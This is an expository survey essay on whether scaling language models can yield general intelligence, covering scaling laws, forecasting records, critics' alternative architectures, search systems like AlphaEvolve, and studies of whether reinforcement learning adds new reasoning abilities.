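*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020) gives the fullest argument that language models in particular could become generally intelligent. Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote it just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. The strong form of Branwen's hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

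To explain why guessing the next word would lead to sophisticated behaviour, Branwen follows a model through its training and counts bits per character. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers someone would need, on average, to identify the next character given the model's prediction. An untrained model starts at 8 bits. It soon learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes about every five characters, which lowers the figure to about 5. Learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", lowers it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

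After that, mistakes become rarer and each one contributes less to the total. A model that guesses at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right, though any reader would notice the difference. Branwen estimated that people manage about 0.7 bits per character and that models were still more than 0.4 bits behind. He argues that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction," because the remaining gap contains everything that requires thought, such as knowing that ice cream hardens in a freezer or working out what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests believes about the others.

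Branwen also suggests how training could produce understanding rather than memorisation. He calls neural networks "lazy" because they learn shortcuts first. A network can store thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first it memorises. But it can't store every sum on the internet. With enough varied examples, the general method becomes the most compact way to predict them all, and the network learns it.

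Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was then its chief scientist, used the example of a detective novel to make a similar case in 2023. On the last page, the detective names the murderer. To predict that name well, a reader has to have followed the plot, the characters and the clues. Sutskever concluded that predicting text well enough means understanding whatever produced it.

Defenders of scaling can answer the Persephone example by pointing to the variety of the training data. A model trained on the whole internet has to predict weather reports from Sydney as well as Athens, and the more varied the data, the fewer bad explanations will fit it.

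Branwen's argument is about ideal prediction, and real training might stop well short of the ideal, as it did when Vafa and colleagues' network learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's law. Branwen shared this worry. He had always found the argument "too much like a magic trick", because a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent but nobody could show that a real network would get close to perfect before it ran out of text. GPT-3 changed his mind because it kept improving as predicted.

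The other limit is that people who understood the seasons wrote much of the text, so a model can get better at predicting it by learning explanations that people already have. This may be real understanding, but it is not yet explanatory creativity, and showing that one leads to the other requires a further argument.

### A formula for the loss

Branwen could make numerical predictions because researchers at OpenAI had found that a model's errors fall smoothly as it grows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the best-known version of this scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

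L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that determine how large these two terms are and how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

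Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94.

This loss corresponds to giving the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14%. Chinchilla's limited data adds about twice as much to its loss as its limited size does. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute and did better on almost every test. Many developers concluded that they had been making their models too big and training them on too little data.

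Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data would take a hundred times the compute and, by this formula, would lower the loss only from 1.94 to 1.81.

The published constants were slightly wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from one of the paper's graphs and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For Chinchilla these give nearly the same total, about 1.97, but the part that more parameters and data could remove falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Researchers therefore don't know very precisely the size of this small remainder, which is where Branwen believed the hard thinking is.

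### What a lower loss buys

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, but not to predict what the model will be able to do. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt to forecast the performance of GPT-3's successors, notes that benchmark scores can't be derived directly from the laws for loss, because the benchmarks test different tasks from the one the model trains on. Branwen calculated how far the loss would fall with a thousand times more compute, but said he didn't know what a model with that loss would have learned and had heard of nobody who did.

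Defenders can now point to a longer record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's own measurements of loss, which the company calls log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The figures are much lower than Chinchilla's because the test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, and code is easier to predict than prose. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

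Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as evidence that pretraining is still producing gains, although many people had thought its gains were running out. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

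LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the change of pace, arguing in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and should not be extrapolated. But even on this account, the loss fell again once OpenAI scaled up, as the scaling hypothesis predicts.

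The same data also show that loss does not fully determine capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### From bigger models to longer practice

Defenders of scaling now usually use the term broadly, to include compute for reinforcement learning and reasoning as well as pretraining. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published graphs in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily each time the company multiplied the compute for either one. As with pretraining, each regular gain required a much larger increase in compute than the last. Developers had found another way to improve models by scaling, though researchers disagree about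 whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out ones the model already had.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much the newer methods contribute. Among reasoning models with public parameters and the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining.

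Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a broad version of the view. In 2017 he wrote in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, which include compute, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. He told Patel in a February 2026 interview that he still believed this. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which he thought could come as early as 2026. He was a little more cautious there, expecting the AI to be similar in form to existing language models but allowing for a different architecture or different training.

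Some people think general intelligence has already arrived. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter, compares pretrained language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that marked the change from special-purpose to general-purpose machines. Computers have since become far faster, but ENIAC was already general. The chapter argues that a model that can attempt any task someone can describe is likewise already general, and that later improvements are a matter of degree. This purest form of the modest scaling view avoids Deutsch's objection by using a much weaker definition, under which a system can be generally intelligent and bad at most things.

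### More compute or better ideas?

Developers of language models have never relied on size alone. They also improve their algorithms, so that a given amount of compute produces a better model. If most of the progress came from these improvements, the history of language models would look like weaker evidence that scaling is enough without new ideas.

Anson Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of more compute and better algorithms in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement.

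Many algorithms help more at larger scale, so the gains from algorithms and from compute are hard to separate cleanly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a much larger run 4 times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes a real case. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of the period in small models and could account for only a tiny part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

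Branwen thought that older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. But if the efficiency gap keeps widening with scale, the older networks might have needed more compute than anyone could buy. Rapid progress through scaling seems to have required at least one good idea first. A defender of scaling can accept this and reply that researchers now have the transformer, so the question is whether they need another idea as important.

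Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, divided the progress differently. They took the best public model recipe and the best public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. Over those six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The data improved because people collected much more of it and became better at filtering it. GPT-2's main collection contained only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked.

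Patel and Han's largest training runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 300,000 times fewer than Kimi K2's pretraining. They warn that large models may be less sensitive to data quality, and that better architectures were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Still, the experiment suggests that a lot of progress attributed to scale or clever algorithms came from patient work on training data.

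### The forecasting record

Defenders of scaling also say they have predicted events better than their critics. When GPT-3 appeared, many researchers thought its gains were moderate for such a huge expense, as Branwen recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

The most thorough recent check of AI forecasts is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of them with what happened. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months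 would have worked pretty well. In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, reasoning time and the software that lets models act as agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. All four have so far, though his own numerical forecasts were often too low.

Forecasters did better in another check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results and found that most were close.

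| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
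| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |

More than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the survey in the last row, and their median forecast was wrong by nearly three decades. Todd had given the same milestone only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

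This forecasting record should make people take the defenders of scaling more seriously, but it is mainly evidence about the speed of progress. Someone could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about whether the same methods lead to general intelligence, particularly if general intelligence needs something that no benchmark measures.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's views show that the two questions can have different answers. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, and early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress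 in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

But Patel has not concluded that today's models are generally intelligent. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement (2026)*, he says that they are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He expects scaled-up models to become very good at AI research and then find whatever is missing. He argues that AI research suits them because its results are easy to check and because most advances have needed persistence and wide knowledge more than new theory. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

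This is an indirect version of the scaling view, and Deutsch's objection to fixed objectives applies to it. One critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague concepts into measures that a system can improve on without cheating. Patel replied that AI research already has such measures, starting with the loss on unseen text. But the loss couldn't distinguish GPT-4o from o3, so it misses some of what makes a model capable. The other measures he suggested are better. One is how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

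### What the doubters say

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Defenders of scaling can reply that researchers in the same field expected to wait until the 2050s for a result that came in 2026. That error is a reason to trust the survey less, but it doesn't show that the opposite view is right. It was about how soon machines would achieve a particular result, and the AAAI question was about whether one approach could lead to general intelligence. "Current approaches" also meant something narrower in March 2025, when companies had been using reinforcement learning for reasoning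 in their products for only a few months. Some of the 76% may have been rejecting a version of scaling that the companies have since expanded.

Sutskever's doubts are harder to dismiss, because he did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was returning to an "age of research", only with bigger computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought that models generalise much worse than people and that nobody quite knows why. These doubts are compatible with his argument about the detective novel, which he didn't withdraw, because perfect prediction could require understanding even if current training is a poor way to get there.

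Defenders of scaling got a partial answer to their critics in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell faster than before and its models began to prove famous theorems. It is unclear how much of this progress came from scale and how much from the research Sutskever called for. If gw is right about the two years of accumulated work, both sides could cite this progress as evidence for their view.

Sutskever had also warned in 2024 that there is only one internet. That year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. In Hoffmann's formula, a fixed D means a fixed data term, and adding parameters cannot reduce it. Defenders expect to get around the limit with model-generated text, reinforcement learning, and better ways to learn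 from limited data. Patel and Han did not test generated text. They point out that if it adds little, pretraining will lose its main source of progress, though they say they have no particular reason to expect that.

Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla constants and now works at Google DeepMind, has one of the longer timelines among people who follow these trends closely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of AI surpassing every expert by then at more than 50%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is closer to Kokotajlo. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence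 within a year if nobody slows down.

Erdil expects long timelines because he doubts that AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and data could improve themselves by many orders of magnitude just by finding better algorithms. This view implies that progress will depend on building more chips and gathering more data, which is slow. Critics of scaling sometimes cite long timelines like his as support, but he doesn't claim that scaling will fail. His view is in some ways more faithful to the bitter lesson than Kokotajlo's.

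### Could scaling fail?

Scaling in the narrow sense is easy to test, because Hoffmann's formula predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, and a large model's measured loss could turn out to be different. Critics have also made testable predictions. *Larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay from the years after GPT-3, made one that is now very hard to defend. It predicted that GPT-3's successors would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that little would come of their improvements in abstract reasoning.

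The broad sense is less well defined. When pretraining seemed to slow down, defenders added reinforcement learning and reasoning time, and they could later add generated data, new architectures or anything else that helps, as long as it uses a lot of compute. Suppose a company builds an undisputed AGI in 2032 with a thousand times today's compute and a completely new way of learning from experience. Defenders would credit scaling, and Sutskever would credit research. The claim that scaling is enough no longer predicts anything if both can do this whatever happens.

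The ambitious scaling view becomes testable again if its defenders specify what they would hold fixed and how much of everything else they would need. A fairly clear version is that a transformer trained by prediction and reinforcement learning will meet some stated standard of general intelligence with no more than a thousand times the compute of 2026. Patel suggests a standard that even Deutsch might respect, which is that a model trained on nothing written after 1700 works out general relativity. If models kept failing such a test as their compute grew a thousandfold, that would be strong evidence against the ambitious scaling view. Few defenders have committed to a figure, and without one they can always respond to a failure by saying that more compute is needed.

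In Patel's indirect route, scaled-up models would find the missing algorithm themselves. The resulting AGI might not be a language model, so people could disagree about whether scaling had been enough. Such a discovery would still count against Deutsch's view, because programs trained towards fixed objectives would have supplied the missing idea.

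## The case for combining learned models with search, experiment or built-in structure

Rich Sutton wrote the essay that defenders of scaling quote most often, but he doesn't expect language models to become generally intelligent at any size. Patel, who interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), summarizes his reason as being that the models can't learn on the job, so someone will have to invent an architecture that can. Several other well-known researchers agree that learning from examples isn't enough, though each would add something different.

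### Novel or good

Sutton, in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026, repeats an old joke about a reviewer who calls a researcher's work novel and good, then adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this exactly describes generative AI, by which he means any model that learns from examples to produce more things like them. What such a model takes from its training data is usually good, because people made it or because it records something real, but it isn't new. The rest of its output comes from chance, since the model picks each token partly at random, and is new but good only by luck.

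A model could make discoveries by luck if it had a way to identify its lucky guesses. Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work and keeping those. Evolution, science and an animal's trial-and-error learning all work this way. The variation can be guided, as it is when a good scientist chooses theories to test, but someone who already knew the answer would have nothing to discover. In Sutton's view, a pretrained model produces plenty of variation but has no means of evaluating it, so it can't keep the best. A person can provide the evaluation by asking for ten pictures and picking one, and so can an explicit goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a high reward.

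The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* lists systems that Sutton credits with true discovery, including the Go program AlphaGo, the coding agent Claude Code and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is an awkward case for him because it learned mainly from examples, proteins whose shapes laboratories had already determined, and then correctly predicted many shapes that nobody had determined. Those predictions were both novel and good, and they owed little to luck, because a model that has learned a real regularity can apply it to cases outside its training data.

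Sutton could argue that such predictions aren't discoveries because they follow from what was already in the data, but by that standard a brilliant move in Go isn't a discovery either, because it follows from the rules. His point about evaluation still holds, because even a model that often produces good, novel results will also make mistakes, and nobody can build on the good results without some way to separate them from the mistakes.

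He also thinks networks learn with too little variation. Training starts from small random connection strengths, but the standard algorithm adds no randomness after that, and networks tend to lose their ability to learn as training continues. His group addresses this by occasionally resetting a little-used unit to random values. His longer-term plan, the Oak architecture, is an agent that starts with no specialist knowledge, acts in an environment, and builds increasingly abstract concepts from the feedback. The Decoder notes that the plan depends on reliable continual learning, which nobody has achieved because networks often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new.

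### Programs, world models and symbols

François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, would combine learned models with a search for programs. Given unlimited computing power, a system with no intelligence could solve any puzzle by trying every possibility, so he cares about solving puzzles with little computation and little experience. His ARC puzzles test this. Case and Danger describe the first two versions in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule. Most people can solve most of them, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

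Chollet's preferred method is program synthesis, in which a system looks for a program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. One program might find the largest shape and paint it red. A few examples can be enough, because not many short programs fit them all by accident. The search is hard because there are so many possible programs. With 50 basic operations, there are about 10¹⁷ programs that are ten operations long. Chollet would therefore use a neural network to guess which branches are promising, much as Go programs do, and let the search find the exact program. He thinks the industry's concentration on language models has delayed this kind of work. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years".

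Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, starts from video instead of puzzles. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why a method that works well for text works badly for video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next video frame, and much of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable.

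LeCun's alternative, which he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains two networks together. An encoder turns each input into an abstract representation, and a predictor uses one representation to predict another. Ideally the encoder leaves out whatever is unpredictable and keeps everything else. The designers have to prevent the encoder from giving the same output for every input, which would make prediction trivial. LeCun compares a good representation to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature without describing where the individual molecules are.

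A system with good representations could become a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. It could then plan in an unfamiliar situation by searching for actions that lead to the state it wants. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta described an early version, V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, then controlled robot arms in laboratories it had no data from. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that planning with abstract predictions can work, but V-JEPA 2 is still far from being an AI scientist.

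LeCun's view is further from Deutsch's than his talk of abstraction might suggest. He accepts that some scientific models predict accurately without explaining anything. He also argues that human intelligence is not general, because evolution shaped it for survival and a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. Sutton considers new methods for learning world models from examples to be more mimicry. He and LeCun may disagree less than this suggests, because LeCun's planner evaluates imagined actions by comparing their predicted results with a goal, and Sutton's own agents would build models of the world.

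Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbols. In one experiment he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied the other digits but still put 0 at the end. Someone who understands the rule "the output is the same as the input" can apply it to any number, because the rule contains a variable that can stand for anything. The network had only learned what each digit did in its examples. Marcus concluded that designers should build in variables, and operations on them, alongside learning. The experiment shows how a network can answer every training example correctly without having the rule a person would see in them. It doesn't show what today's networks can't do, because they are vastly larger and have learned many rules that work on new cases.

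### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve follows Sutton's three steps closely. It has been applied to the kissing problem, which is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11, where the best known arrangement had 592 spheres. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which for this problem would go roughly as follows.

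1. A user writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores any proposed answer. Here it checks that every sphere touches the central one and that none of them overlap, then counts them.
2. The user supplies a simple starting program and perhaps some advice.
3. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
4. The evaluator runs each new program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores the best arrangement it finds.
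5. The higher-scoring programs become the material for the next round.

In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program doesn't have to contain the answer, because it searches for improvements to the best arrangement found so far. A single compute-heavy call to the language model can therefore start a search that tests millions of candidates with little compute. Programs that search widely tend to do well at first, but programs that make fine adjustments tend to replace them later.

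AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that across more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. Outside pure mathematics, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a neural network for planning the flow of electricity through a grid, raising the share of cases in which the network found workable solutions from 14% to more than 88%.

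*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts the results of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, among the first on open problems to come from a language model. FunSearch found a larger cap set, a collection of points in a special kind of grid with no three in a line, raising the record in eight dimensions from 496 points to 512. It could evolve only a single short function, needed millions of samples from its language model, and did no better with a larger model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of code, needs only thousands of samples and benefits from stronger models, so in this case scaling and search help each other.

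However, stronger models are not always the best choice. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars. Runs that used only the best models sometimes did worse than runs that included some weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety. We would expect this from Sutton's account, which treats variation as valuable in itself. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

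AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements steadily raise the score, and it sometimes struggles when they don't. It also tends to produce an object without an explanation. The coordinates of 593 spheres don't show why so many fit, or whether 594 would. Other systems can sometimes provide a proof. The finite field Kakeya problem asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, DeepMind's Deep Think proved it correct, and AlphaProof translated the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. AlphaEvolve's construction for a related problem inspired the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the paper, to write a new paper of his own.

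AlphaProof applies generate-and-test to proofs. A network proposes steps in Lean's formal language, a search program explores the promising ones, and Lean rejects any step that is invalid. DeepMind trained the network by reinforcement learning on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. Lean doesn't give partial credit for a nearly correct proof, so the network may have nothing to learn from on a very hard problem. AlphaProof therefore generates variations of the problem, some of them easier, and trains on those first. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and their combined score was enough for a silver medal.

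### Leaving out the neural network

Case and Danger took the opposite approach and tested how much a program could do without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, is purely symbolic, so its facts and methods are all explicit code. It attempts an ARC puzzle by evolving a population of short programs, penalising length and errors to favour those that describe the example grids most compactly. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide what it tries, using concepts that nearly everyone shares, such as movement and counting.

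AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest with about 24%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, so AlexNot probably solved some puzzles that NVARC missed, though the 24% and 31.53% scores may come from different sets of puzzles.

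Large models are now far ahead of both. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. AlexNot is more impressive by Chollet's measure, because it needs only about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor and no pretraining on internet text. But its developers gave it many of the right concepts, and a defender of the bitter lesson would expect it to stop improving when they run out of concepts to add.

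### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Generate-and-test can also happen during training, as it does in reinforcement learning with a verifier. If this gives a model abilities that it didn't get from pretraining, then today's language models already have the step that Sutton says is missing. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, then pretraining still limits what the model can do.

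Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose that a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 60% but lowers B to zero. The average scores on the two problems are then:

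| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than base models on the first attempt, which makes them much better to use, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one comparison of models with 32 billion parameters, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Some of this lead could come from lucky guesses over many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them it had written at least one sound solution.

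A simple feature of the training explains why this might happen. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a widely used algorithm, GRPO, judges each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is then 0 too (in practice, a tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem. Plain reinforcement learning can therefore only build on what the model already gets right occasionally.

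Cai and colleagues got past this with three rounds of training. In each round, they showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond its limit, then applied reinforcement learning. The share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base model, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher provided the new ideas, so the experiment shows how a model can absorb them, not how it might think of them.

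The main evidence on the other side comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it learned to solve some problems the base model never solved, no matter how many attempts the base model was given.

Yang (2026) included a later version of that model in a study of 20 publicly released models, *What Outcome RL Buys*. Yang divided each model's improvement into three parts: finishing its answer before it ran out of tokens, being right more often when it finished, and solving problems that the base model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. On physics, at the length limit used in training, the ProRL model's whole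 gain came from finishing in time. All 20 models had started from base models that could already reason at length, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Physics also differs from the logic puzzles on which ProRL's gains were most striking.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both losses and gains in the same model after training it only on mathematics. The trained model usually solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts than the base model did. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely got right, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the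 base model's answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a much faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model would never use binary search.

Researchers can be more certain about what is new if they control everything the model has seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a network from scratch on an invented language in which each step replaces one string of letters with another. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c", and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then gave the network problems that were too long to solve one step at a time within its token limit, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. After thousands of rounds of training, it began to combine steps, going straight from "bae" to "a",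 and reused these shortcuts on new problems. None of the shortcuts had appeared in its pretraining examples. The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, whereas the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

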